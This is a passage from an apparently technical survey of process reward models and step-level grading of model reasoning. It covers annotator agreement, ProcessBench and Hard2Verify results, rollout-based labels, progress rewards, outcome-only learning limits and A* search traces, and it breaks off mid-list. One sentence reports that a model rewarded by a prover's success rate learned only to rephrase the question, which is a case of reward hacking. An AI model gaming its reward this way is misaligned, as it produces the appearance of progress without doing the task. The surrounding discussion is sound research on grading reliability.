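Any score for a model judge depends on the human labels behind it. When two of Uesato and colleagues' raters looked for the first error in a training solution, they agreed 92% of the time. When they judged whether a right-answer trace was correct throughout, they agreed 87% of the time. These figures look similar, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.915 for the training solutions and only 0.34 for the right-answer traces. It is defined as

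$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance. The reported figures imply that chance agreement was about 6% for locating the first error and about 80% for the yes-or-no judgement, because most right-answer traces were acceptable and raters usually said so. Much of the fall in kappa therefore comes from how rare the errors were. Even so, agreement should be easier on a yes-or-no question than on an exact location, and it was lower. Uesato and colleagues' explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer often has a clear mistake, while mistakes behind right answers are subtler.

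Graders disagree more when the mathematics is harder. For the benchmark *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people with doctoral-level expertise find the earliest error in solutions by twelve open models. An error could be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification. The annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

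Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more read it, and the researchers discarded it if no three of the five gave the same verdict. They discarded about 30% of solutions in total. Among those they kept, the share on which the first three annotators agreed was:

| Problem set | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
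| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The 3,400 cases that remain in ProcessBench are those on which people eventually agreed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that excluding the others may have removed particularly hard problems, so a judge's score probably overstates how well it would do on unfiltered solutions.

In the same annotations, a right answer is weaker evidence of correct steps when the problems are harder. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

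### Finding errors in harder mathematics

A judge that always answered "no error" would be right about every sound solution. To prevent this from earning a good score, ProcessBench combines the accuracy *a* on solutions with errors and the accuracy *b* on solutions without them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The judge that always says "no error" has *a* = 0, so it scores zero.

When ProcessBench came out in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. The other open PRMs they tested scored 42.1 or less, including Math-Shepherd, which learned from rollout labels and scored 31.5. Zheng and colleagues say the best prompted models did better because they could write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which these PRMs could not do. Human-style labels still seem to help PRMs. In the ProcessBench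 comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a PRM with large-scale step supervision did best overall, and a PRM trained on pseudo-labels did very badly.

ProcessBench mostly contains solutions by fairly weak models to problems with short answers. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which require a proof or another open-ended response. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, and mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps. They failed a step if it contained a mistake, used a result without adequate support or depended on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of steps were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got over half its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions.

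These are some of the judges' scores, again combining accuracy on correct and incorrect cases:

| Judge | Every step | First error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 21.3 |

The Qwen PRM scores 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 for finding the first error on this test, so a good ProcessBench score is weak evidence that a PRM can check olympiad proofs. The rule that every step built on a mistake is wrong may partly explain the model's low score for judging every step, but it can't explain the low score for finding the first error. Stronger models have appeared since October 2025, and they would probably do better than GPT-5 on this test.

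### Steps outside mathematics

Judges have also been tested on agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its thinking mode judged 81.6% of steps correctly and found the first error in 65.8% of cases. GPT-5.2 scored 70.1% and 58.3% on the same measures. In a test from *CatchBench* (2026), a judge must name the step that caused an agent's run to fail. GPT-5.5 was right 45.2% of the time, and repeated runs with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 gave 45.2% to 50.0%. These scores aren't comparable with the mathematical ones. Naming the decisive mistake requires judging cause as well as validity, and the judges saw at most 1,500 characters of each step. But the scores do suggest that step grading is still not easy for newer models.

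Agreement also depends on what the grader has to decide. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a system that searches documents before answering and uses the open model QwQ-32B to label its steps. The research team regraded 50 runs by hand and agreed with 84% of the labels. In a separate audit by a frontier model, kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches, and 0.12 for reasoning steps. For reasoning steps, the judge had to decide whether the text provided "new useful information", a criterion vague enough that two competent graders could easily disagree. The 0.12 is imprecise, however, because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit.

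For factual questions, a grader also has to choose between agreement with the supplied documents and truth. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, give the example of a document which states that the novel *1984* appeared in 1949. An answer that Orwell wrote it in 1949 seems to match the document, but he wrote it in 1948. (They use "faithfulness" for agreement with the documents, which is closer to groundedness as defined earlier.)

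One group of annotators compared each sentence of an answer with the documents, and a separate group then checked whether the sentence was true, using outside sources if necessary. An ordinary process reward model trained on the truth labels had an F1 score of 0.32 at identifying false sentences. A model that first judged agreement with the documents and then reasoned about truth reached 0.34. Errors were rare in this data, which makes a high F1 score difficult, but both models were still unreliable at finding them.

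### A grader trained without labels

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without human step labels or known answers, using judgements already implicit in a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Their method inserts a "+" after each step before a supposed first error and a "−" after the error. If there is no supposed error, every step gets a "+". The method then adds up the log probabilities that the language model gives to these marks, as in the first-error training objective from the previous section.

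Suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.95 after the multiplication step in the pen trace, 0.40 after the addition step and 0.70 after the subtraction step. The possibilities then compare as follows, leaving out the logarithms:

| Supposed first error | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 = 12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 12 + 2 = 14 | 0.95 × 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 12 − 2 = 10 | 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.30 | 0.11 |
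| None | 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.70 | 0.27 |

The method would choose the addition step. To make these judgements more reliable, Gadetsky and colleagues put several marked solutions in the same input, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. But the score could then become very high when every solution was marked as having its error at the same position, even if the marks were wrong, so they added a correction.

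They then turned the same language model into a PRM and trained it with reinforcement learning to choose error positions with high joint scores. The training data were the PRM800K solutions without their labels. The trained PRM grades each solution separately.

| ProcessBench subset | Same model scoring solutions one at a time | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
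| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |

The gains are large, but the baseline is a judge that gives its verdict without writing any reasoning. Zheng and colleagues had earlier asked the same Qwen model to write eight critiques and taken the majority verdict, which averaged 52.2 across the four subsets, compared with about 48 for the unsupervised PRM. The PRM needs much less compute because it doesn't have to write eight critiques, but there is no evidence here that it judges better than the original model does when that model writes out its reasoning.

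Gadetsky and colleagues also had PRMs choose among eight solutions from a math model. The unsupervised PRM chose a correct answer 60.1% of the time on average across three benchmarks, and the supervised ones ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%. These similar scores are weak evidence that the PRMs grade equally well, because the test barely separates good graders from bad ones. Math-Shepherd and the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K both scored 60.4%, although their ProcessBench scores were 31.5 and 56.5. Gadetsky and colleagues accept that their PRM may locate errors less accurately than the best supervised ones, but argue that it is still useful for choosing solutions. They also report promising results from using it as a reward in reinforcement learning.

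The "unsupervised" PRM's standard comes from what the language model learned to associate with correct and incorrect marks, and from the researchers' decision to look for a first error. Gadetsky and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how plausible an error position is, but plausibility to a language model is not the same as validity.

### Do graders reward what looks plausible?

The same worry applies to graders trained on human labels, since they may learn what a correct step usually looks like rather than how to check one. Lightman and colleagues publish several mistakes that their PRM missed. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag holding one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The PRM accepted a plausible but wrong solution that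 counts five successful outcomes out of 30, one for each colour. There are ten, because Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour he received and he can return either one.

Pandit and colleagues find a similar pattern in other models. The weaker judges in their test marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the incorrect ones, as calculated from its published scores. A judge that can't follow an argument seems to accept it by default.

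Evidence also suggests that graders do more than recognize a style. The advantage of Lightman and colleagues' PRM over majority voting grew as it had more solutions to choose from. If the PRM rewarded only polish, a larger pool would have given it more chances to choose a polished wrong answer. On the easiest fifth of problems, the outcome-supervised model got slightly worse as the pool grew, while the PRM did not. Training on convincing wrong answers probably helped, since these look better than they are. In the small-scale experiments, Lightman and colleagues estimated that selecting data this way was 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

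These tests score only final answers, and a PRM can be fairly good at choosing right answers while being poor at finding errors. Uesato and colleagues' trace errors are better evidence. Among solutions with right answers, using a reward model to choose solutions cut the trace error of the model trained on human-written solutions from 11.4% to about 4%. The reward models must have responded to something in the steps that human raters also cared about. The raters may have missed some of the same errors as the reward models, but they had reference solutions, and the problems were easy enough to check.

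The objection is therefore strongest when the mathematics is too hard for the grader and there is no final answer to check. Olympiad proofs meet both conditions for most of the judges that Pandit and colleagues tested. A strong judge may be good enough to filter such proofs, but a developer who trains on the proofs that pass also trains on the mistakes the judge misses.

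## Can a step be judged by where it leads?

A grader has to understand a step to judge it, and many model judges don't understand the steps in olympiad proofs. When a problem has a known final answer, a developer can label steps without that understanding. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and a program counts how many completions reach the right answer. These counts estimate the value function, the last of the definitions of correctness given earlier. Developers can produce them by the million, but they can differ a lot from a careful human reader's labels.

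### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, built an early data set of this kind. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they gave a model, which they called the completer, the problem and the solution up to that step. They then sampled *K* continuations (rollouts) with final answers *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a<sub>K</sub>*. If *a\** is the right answer, the soft label is the share of rollouts that reach it:

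$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The hard label records only whether any rollout does:

$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If three of eight rollouts succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

Wang and colleagues labelled the steps in about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, using eight rollouts per step from a 7-billion-parameter completer, and trained a PRM on the hard labels. When they used the PRM to choose among 256 solutions from a 67-billion-parameter model, the chosen answer was right on 47.0% of MATH500 problems, compared with 45.3% for an outcome-supervised reward model and 45.4% for majority voting. They also used the PRM to reward each step in reinforcement learning with PPO, which raised Mistral-7B's MATH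 score from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for an outcome-supervised reward. The method produced these modest gains without human step labels.

Sampling eight rollouts after every step of a long solution takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, which uses fewer rollouts by finding the first error with binary search. Suppose a 16-step solution ends in a wrong answer. The method samples rollouts after step 8. If any of them reaches the correct answer, it treats the first eight steps as correct and searches the second half. If none does, it searches the first half. Four tests narrow 16 candidate steps to one, so at eight rollouts per test the search takes 32 rollouts instead of 128. For *M* steps and *k* rollouts per test, the number of rollouts grows with *k* log *M*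 rather than *kM*.

Luo and colleagues state that this reasoning assumes no false positives or negatives. If the verdict at step 8 is wrong, the search continues in the wrong half, and later tests never check the other half.

OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree so that later searches can branch from them. It prioritises rollouts that reached a wrong answer from a point where the model usually succeeded, for much the same reason that Lightman and colleagues chose convincing wrong solutions. This produced more than 1.5 million step labels. A PRM trained on them, combined with weighted voting, raised a Gemini Pro model's MATH500 score from 51% to 69.4%, though part of that gain presumably came from the voting.

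### Two ways the label goes wrong

Rollout labels can reject a sound step and accept a false one. Suppose a model working on an olympiad problem makes a correct and useful substitution, but completes the hard algebra that remains only one time in 20. The chance that all eight rollouts fail, giving the step 0 out of 8, is 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or 66%. A false step can be accepted if the model later corrects it, as when it writes "12 + 2 = 14" in the problem about Ana's pens but notices the mistake in five of eight rollouts.

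| Step | Follows from what came before | Successful rollouts | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct substitution | yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 + 2 = 14 | no | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 |

Changing the threshold can't fix both labels, because any threshold low enough to accept the substitution also accepts the false sum. More rollouts wouldn't fix the soft labels either, since they would settle near 0.05 for the substitution and 0.6 for the false sum, still ranking the false sum higher.

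Hard labels count a step as correct if at least one rollout from it reaches the right answer, so using more rollouts makes both sound and false steps more likely to pass. A false step from which the model recovers one time in 20 passes 34% of the time with eight rollouts and 96% of the time with 64. Whether a step counts as correct therefore depends partly on the number of rollouts, which has nothing to do with the step itself.

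Both errors occur in real data. *SCAN*, a study of noise in rollout labels, reports that the models used for annotation tend to both underestimate and overestimate how correct steps are.

### The same step, a different model

The label on the substitution would also change if the model improved, even though the step and the problem stayed the same. If the model, after further training, succeeded 60% of the time from that point, the chance of eight failures in a row would fall below 0.1%, and the hard label would almost certainly be 1. Yang and colleagues' comparison of labels from two models also showed that labels depend on the model.

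When steps are judged by where they lead, their labels depend on what the model can do when the labels are collected. If a developer collects labels only once, at the start of training, they go out of date as the model changes. Collecting them again after each round keeps them current, but it also changes the standard for a correct step from round to round.

A separate, fixed completer avoids this. In *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2024), a small model writes the solutions and a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model generates eight rollouts per step. A step counts as correct if more than a set number of its rollouts succeed. A PRM trained on these labels scores the small model's solutions, and training then makes the higher-scoring ones more likely relative to the lower-scoring ones. After three rounds, Gemma-2B scored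 44.0% on GSM8K, compared with 34.7% for a version of STaR. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model's mathematical ability, since STaR didn't use a larger model.

When the completer is a fixed, larger model, a step's label is stable apart from sampling noise, but it measures whether that model can finish from there. A strong completer will reject fewer sound steps than a weak one, but it will also recover from more mistakes, so it may accept more false steps.

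### Rollouts, model judges and human labels compared

The most useful comparison of label sources is by a team at Alibaba. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on four data sets. Two had rollout labels, one had labels from a model judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct), and the fourth was PRM800K, with its human labels. They measured how often each PRM chose a right answer from eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks, and how well it found first errors on ProcessBench:

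| Labels | Training samples | Right answer chosen from eight | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best error detection from the smallest data set. The human-labelled set also contains different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The new rollout labels and the judge's labels cover the same solutions, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the labels. The rollout labels gave a higher F1 score on GSM8K, 74.0 against 60.9, but much lower scores on the two olympiad-level subsets, 19.4 against 39.4 and 19.8 against 36.1.

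The PRMs trained on rollouts also failed in different ways. On OlympiadBench, the one trained on the new data accepted only 41.3% of solutions that were correct throughout, while the judge-trained PRM accepted 97.1%. The low rate would be expected if the completers often failed to finish hard problems from correct steps. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data accepted 93.8% of the correct solutions but found only 7.4% of the errors in the incorrect ones. These figures fit the two kinds of label error, but the experiments do not show that label errors caused them.

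The ranking for choosing answers is almost the reverse, with the new rollout labels first, but all four PRMs did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues argue that this test overrates PRMs that give bad reasoning high scores, because it counts a solution as good whenever its answer is right. They also tested the PRMs on ProcessBench solutions that contain an error but reach the right answer. On the 259 such cases from Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error 1.2% of the time, and the one trained on PRM800K did so 28.2% of the time. This weakness is not surprising, because rollouts are most likely to miss a mistake when it still leads to a right answer.

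Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of turning eight rollouts into a label. The more successes they required before accepting a step, the worse the PRM performed. They advise anyone who has to rely on rollouts to accept a step if at least one succeeds. Soft and hard labels performed about equally on the raw data.

To clean up the labels, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollouts and the model judge located the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 samples survived. A PRM trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on the full set with rollout labels. In a larger experiment, hard labels worked substantially better than soft ones after filtering. They explain that a step is either correct or incorrect, so a soft label below 1 on a correct step trains the PRM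 to score it too low.

The filter produced the training data for their released PRMs. The 7-billion-parameter version scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the four in the table. The filter removes cases where a step leads to a right answer but looks invalid to a judge, or looks valid but doesn't lead to a right answer. It would probably remove a solution in which the model writes "12 + 2 = 14" and usually recovers. The PRM therefore gets little training on recoverable mistakes, which it needs to recognize if its job is to check validity.

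### Rewarding progress instead of correctness

These results are evidence against using rollouts to measure validity. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that validity is the wrong target for a step reward anyway, because the reward is meant to help the model find right answers, and a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps along the way. The paper proposes rewarding progress, meaning how much a step changes the chance of success.

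Let *s<sub>h</sub>* be the problem and the steps before step *h*, and let *a<sub>h</sub>* be step *h* itself. Let *Q<sup>μ</sup>*(*s<sub>h</sub>*, *a<sub>h</sub>*) be the probability that a model *μ* reaches the right answer after that step. The step's advantage under *μ* is

$$A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) = Q^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) - Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

For the first step, the term subtracted is the success rate from the bare problem. (This advantage belongs to a single step, unlike the GRPO advantage, which compares a trace with its group.)

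Scoring a step by its advantage, the change it makes to the chance of success, can alter which partial solutions a search keeps. Suppose one step takes a promising solution from a 60% chance of success to 55%, and another takes a poor one from 20% to 40%. Ranking by the ordinary rollout label, which is the success rate after the step, favours the first solution, although its latest step did harm. Ranking by advantage favours the second, because the advantages are −0.05 and +0.20. Feng and colleagues use a related quantity to weight partial solutions, the square root of the ratio between the new value and the old one, which here gives about 0.96 and 1.41.

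Setlur and colleagues do not discard the success rate. For a model *π* in training, they score each step with

$$Q^{\pi}(s_h, a_h) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)$$

where *α* sets the weight on progress. The model *μ*, which they call the prover, should be different from *π*. Standard reinforcement learning on final answers already uses the model's own advantages implicitly, so adding them again gives the same update as the outcome reward alone.

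A prover can be too weak or too strong. A very weak one fails from almost everywhere, and a very strong one succeeds from almost everywhere, so in both cases the advantages are close to zero. One way to make a prover of adjustable strength is to let the original model try *K* times and count a success if any attempt is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. Take two possible next steps, from which single attempts succeed 5% and 20% of the time:

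| *K* | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

In Setlur and colleagues' search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, *K* = 4 worked best, and both 2 and 32 did worse. The prover can even be weaker than the model it helps. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for training a 9-billion-parameter model. But the two models must broadly agree on which steps help, or the two parts of the reward will conflict.

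The egg problem from the first section shows how far progress can depart from validity. The right answer is 19. Trace A multiplies 4 by 6 correctly, while trace D contains two false equations that cancel. Suppose the prover solves the bare problem 70% of the time, and that its success rate is 90% after the correct product and 20% after the false one:

| Trace | First step | Advantage | Second step | Advantage | Total |
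|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 6 = 24 | +0.2 | 24 − 5 = 19 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| D | 4 × 6 = 25 | −0.5 | 25 − 5 = 19 | +0.8 | +0.3 |

The totals match because the intermediate success rates cancel when the advantages are added. This leaves the final result (1 for a right answer) minus the starting success rate, so every right-answer trace for the same problem has the same total. Rewarding progress changes how the credit is divided among the steps. It discourages the false product, which answer-only GRPO would have reinforced in this trace, but it gives the false subtraction the largest reward of the four steps.

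Similarly, if a model correctly guesses, without any argument, that a sequence repeats every four terms, the prover's success rate jumps. A strict grader would reject the step because it does not follow from anything. But a correct restatement of the question earns nothing because it makes no progress. Setlur and colleagues consider this a benefit. When they rewarded steps by a strong prover's success rate instead of its advantage, the model learned to do nothing but rephrase the question.

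With Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH problems, searching with progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome-supervised reward model to choose among complete solutions. In reinforcement learning, progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards and needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. These results all measure final-answer accuracy, which the method was designed to improve. They support using progress to find solutions, but provide no evidence about whether those solutions contain fewer false steps.

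### Step labels from final answers alone

Rollouts use many extra samples to turn the information in a final answer into scores for each step. Jia and colleagues try to recover step labels without extra samples. They also object that rollouts score a step by what comes after it rather than by whether it is right.

Their PRM gives every prefix of a trace a probability *p<sub>t</sub>* that it already contains an error. During training, the only label is whether the final answer is wrong. The method combines the probabilities into a single prediction for the trace:

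$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Training then adjusts the PRM so that this prediction matches the label. Prefixes with higher error probabilities get more weight, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole chain of reasoning. (The *α* here is a temperature, unrelated to the *α* in the progress reward.) Suppose a four-step trace has error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The combined prediction is 0.66 with *α* = 1 and 0.88 with *α* = 0.2. A plain average would be 0.53, and the maximum is 0.9.

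The PRM can learn where errors are because it is trained on many traces. If a kind of opening often appears in traces with right answers, assigning it a high error probability makes the predictions for those traces worse. Assigning a high probability to a step that appears only in failed traces does not have this effect. Jia and colleagues first tried taking the maximum, which fits the weakest-link principle most directly. The PRM quickly learned to make meaningful predictions only for the last prefix, since the complete trace is enough to tell whether the answer is wrong. The softer weights give every prefix some of the training signal.

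Jia and colleagues prove that the true prefix labels are the unique best solution to this training problem if *α* is small enough and error-free prefixes are not too much more common in failed traces than in successful ones. The second condition fails on problems that the model never solves, where even a perfect opening appears only in failed traces. Rollouts have the same limitation, since a sound step on such a problem can get 0 successes out of 8. The method is also weak because it treats a right answer as proof that every step was correct, which is essentially the second axiom of Feng and colleagues. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that flawed reasoning sometimes reaches right answers.

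They trained several kinds of PRM from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the Math-Shepherd solutions. These are the F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| Source of the step signal | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts after every step | 59.2 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
| Rollouts with OmegaPRM's tree search | 44.8 | 18.4 | 30.8 |
| Ranking steps by estimated success | 55.7 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
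| Learned from final answers | 65.7 | 19.9 | 40.2 |

The new method has the best average without rollouts, but it is not the best on the hardest problems. It also relies on some step labels, because Jia and colleagues chose *α* using the MATH part of ProcessBench. All four averages are far below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues obtained from PRM800K with the same base model.

Jia and colleagues also reduced the human step labels in PRM800K to a single label per trace. With the best of the temperatures they tried, a PRM trained on these trace labels came close to one trained on all the step labels. The trace labels came from human judgements of the steps, not from a check of the final answer. Locating the error within a trace therefore seems feasible if the trace label is reliable, and much of the remaining gap may come from using the final answer as that label.

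### How far back can a final answer reach?

Even a perfectly reliable check of the answer contains only limited information about early steps. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, derives a limit that applies to any method that learns from outcomes alone. The argument compares two possibilities that differ only at step *t*, where the step is either good or bad. Immediately afterwards, the two differ by an amount Δ², measured by the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each later step blurs the difference, because good and bad starting points can lead to similar states. If at most a fraction *η* of the difference survives each step, then after all *H* steps at most *η*<sup>*H*−*t*</sup>Δ² remains. When that remainder is small, the number of independent outcomes *n* needed to tell the two apart is at least

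$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

where *ε* is the combined probability of the two kinds of mistake. With *η* = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.1, judging a step needs at least 24 outcomes if ten steps remain, 192 if thirty remain, and about 4,500 if sixty remain. Eight rollouts are too few in all three cases.

Turning the formula around gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance from the end at which *n* outcomes can still be informative. Ignoring a small correction for *ε*, it is

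$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

A million outcomes are enough to judge a step about 110 steps back if *η* = 0.9, but only 32 steps back if *η* = 0.7. Doubling the number of outcomes extends that range by fewer than seven steps when *η* = 0.9 and by about two when *η* = 0.7.

Emadi also shows that correlated rollouts give less information than the same number of independent ones. If the outcomes of *W* rollouts have a pairwise correlation *ρ*, they are equivalent to *W*/(1 + (*W* − 1)*ρ*) independent rollouts. At *ρ* = 0.2, eight rollouts are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and 500 to about 5. This loss occurs when rollouts share something besides the prefix that a developer wants to judge, for example if they all branch from a later point in the trace and inherit a mistake made there. Independent draws from the prefix itself are not affected.

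How much the horizon matters in practice depends on *η*, and the values above are only illustrations. In a rigid calculation where an early mistake always carries through to the answer, *η* is 1, and the final answer is as informative about the first step as about the last. More random sampling makes *η* smaller, according to Emadi. Self-correction should have a similar effect, because a model that usually repairs its mistakes reaches the same answer whether a step was good or bad. If so, final answers will reveal less about individual steps as models get better at correcting themselves.

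Steps beyond the horizon can be judged by checking the trace at intermediate points, since each step then only has to be close to the next check. If every step loses information at the same rate, evenly spaced checks work best. With *η* = 0.7 and a million samples, a 100-step trace needs at least three intermediate checks. These have to come from a person, a model judge or a program that can test the partial solution directly, because the final answer cannot provide them.

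## Does a search algorithm fix which steps are correct?

A program can check every step of a trace that records the moves of a known algorithm. Pathfinding is a natural place to try this because its standard algorithm, A\* (pronounced "A star"), takes about a dozen lines of code, and a log of its moves can serve as a training trace. But A\* often allows more than one next move, so there isn't always a single correct step. Researchers who train models on A\* logs have used several standards of correctness, some of which do not compare the steps with A\* at all.

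### How A\* works

A\* looks for a cheapest path from a start to a goal. On a grid, each free cell is a node, and a move up, down, left or right costs 1. The algorithm keeps an open list of nodes that it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of nodes that it has explored. For each node *n* it computes

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where *g* is the cost of the best path found so far from the start to *n*, and *h*, the heuristic, is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. A common heuristic on a grid is the Manhattan distance, which adds the horizontal and vertical distances and ignores walls. The algorithm repeats these steps:

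1. Move a node with the lowest *f* from the open list to the closed list.
2. If that node is the goal, follow the links back to the start and return the path.
3. Otherwise, add each free neighbour to the open list, with a link back to the node just closed. Skip a neighbour if the algorithm already has an equally good route to it.

The Manhattan distance never falls by more than 1 in a single move, which is enough to guarantee that A\* returns a shortest path.

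At Meta, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, turned runs of A\* into training text. Their program prints a "create" line when a node enters the open list and a "close" line when the node moves to the closed list. Each line gives the node's coordinates, *g* and *h*. In their example, a 3 × 3 maze, the start is (0,2) and the goal is (1,0). The log is below, with *f* and the open list added:

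| Line in the log | *g* | *h* | *f* | Open list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| create (0,2) | 0 | 3 | 3 | (0,2) |
| close (0,2) | 0 | 3 | 3 | empty |
| create (0,1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | (0,1) |
| close (0,1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | empty |
| create (0,0) | 2 | 1 | 3 | (0,0) |
| create (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | (0,0), (1,1) |
| close (0,0) | 2 | 1 | 3 | (1,1) |
| create (1,0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | (1,1), (1,0) |
| close (1,0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | (1,1) |

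The plan follows: (0,2), (0,1), (0,0), (1,0).

After A\* closes (0,1), the cells (0,0) and (1,1) both have an *f* of 3. The rule says to close a node with the lowest *f*, so it allows either. This run closes (0,0), but closing (1,1) would be just as legal and would also lead to the goal in three moves. A second tie comes up at the end, between (1,1) and the goal. A\* can therefore finish this small maze in four ways after closing (0,1):

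- (0,0), then the goal
- (0,0), (1,1), then the goal
- (1,1), then the goal
- (1,1), (0,0), then the goal

All four produce a shortest path, but two of them explore an extra cell.

### Three standards in one paper

Lehnert and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to read a maze, write the A\* log and then write the plan. For comparison, they trained other models to write only the plan.

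In the first experiment, the A\* program always broke ties the same way and listed neighbours in the same order, so each maze had exactly one correct log. An output counted as correct only if every token matched that log. By this standard, closing (1,1) before (0,0) is an error. The prompt does not state the tie-breaking rule, so the models had to learn it from the training data. On more than 90% of test mazes, the models trained on logs wrote thousands of tokens without an error. The smallest of these models, with 15 million parameters, did much better than a plan-only model with 175 million. The plan-only models did especially badly when they had 100,000 training examples or fewer.

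For the second experiment, the A\* program broke ties at random and shuffled the order of neighbours. Any of the four endings could now appear in the training data, so a training trace counted as correct if some run of A\* could have produced it. But Lehnert and colleagues did not apply this standard to the models' own traces. They sampled 64 outputs per maze and counted the maze as solved if at least one contained an optimal plan, regardless of the trace before it. These scores are not comparable with the exact-match ones because the models had 64 attempts and only the plan counted.

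The third standard comes from training a model on its own output. Lehnert and colleagues used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes around a small grid until each is on a dock. A careless push can leave a box permanently stuck. They started with a model of 45 million parameters that had learned to imitate randomized A\* on these puzzles. Each round of further training went as follows:

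1. Sample 32 traces with plans for each training puzzle.
2. Find the shortest one that ends in an optimal plan.
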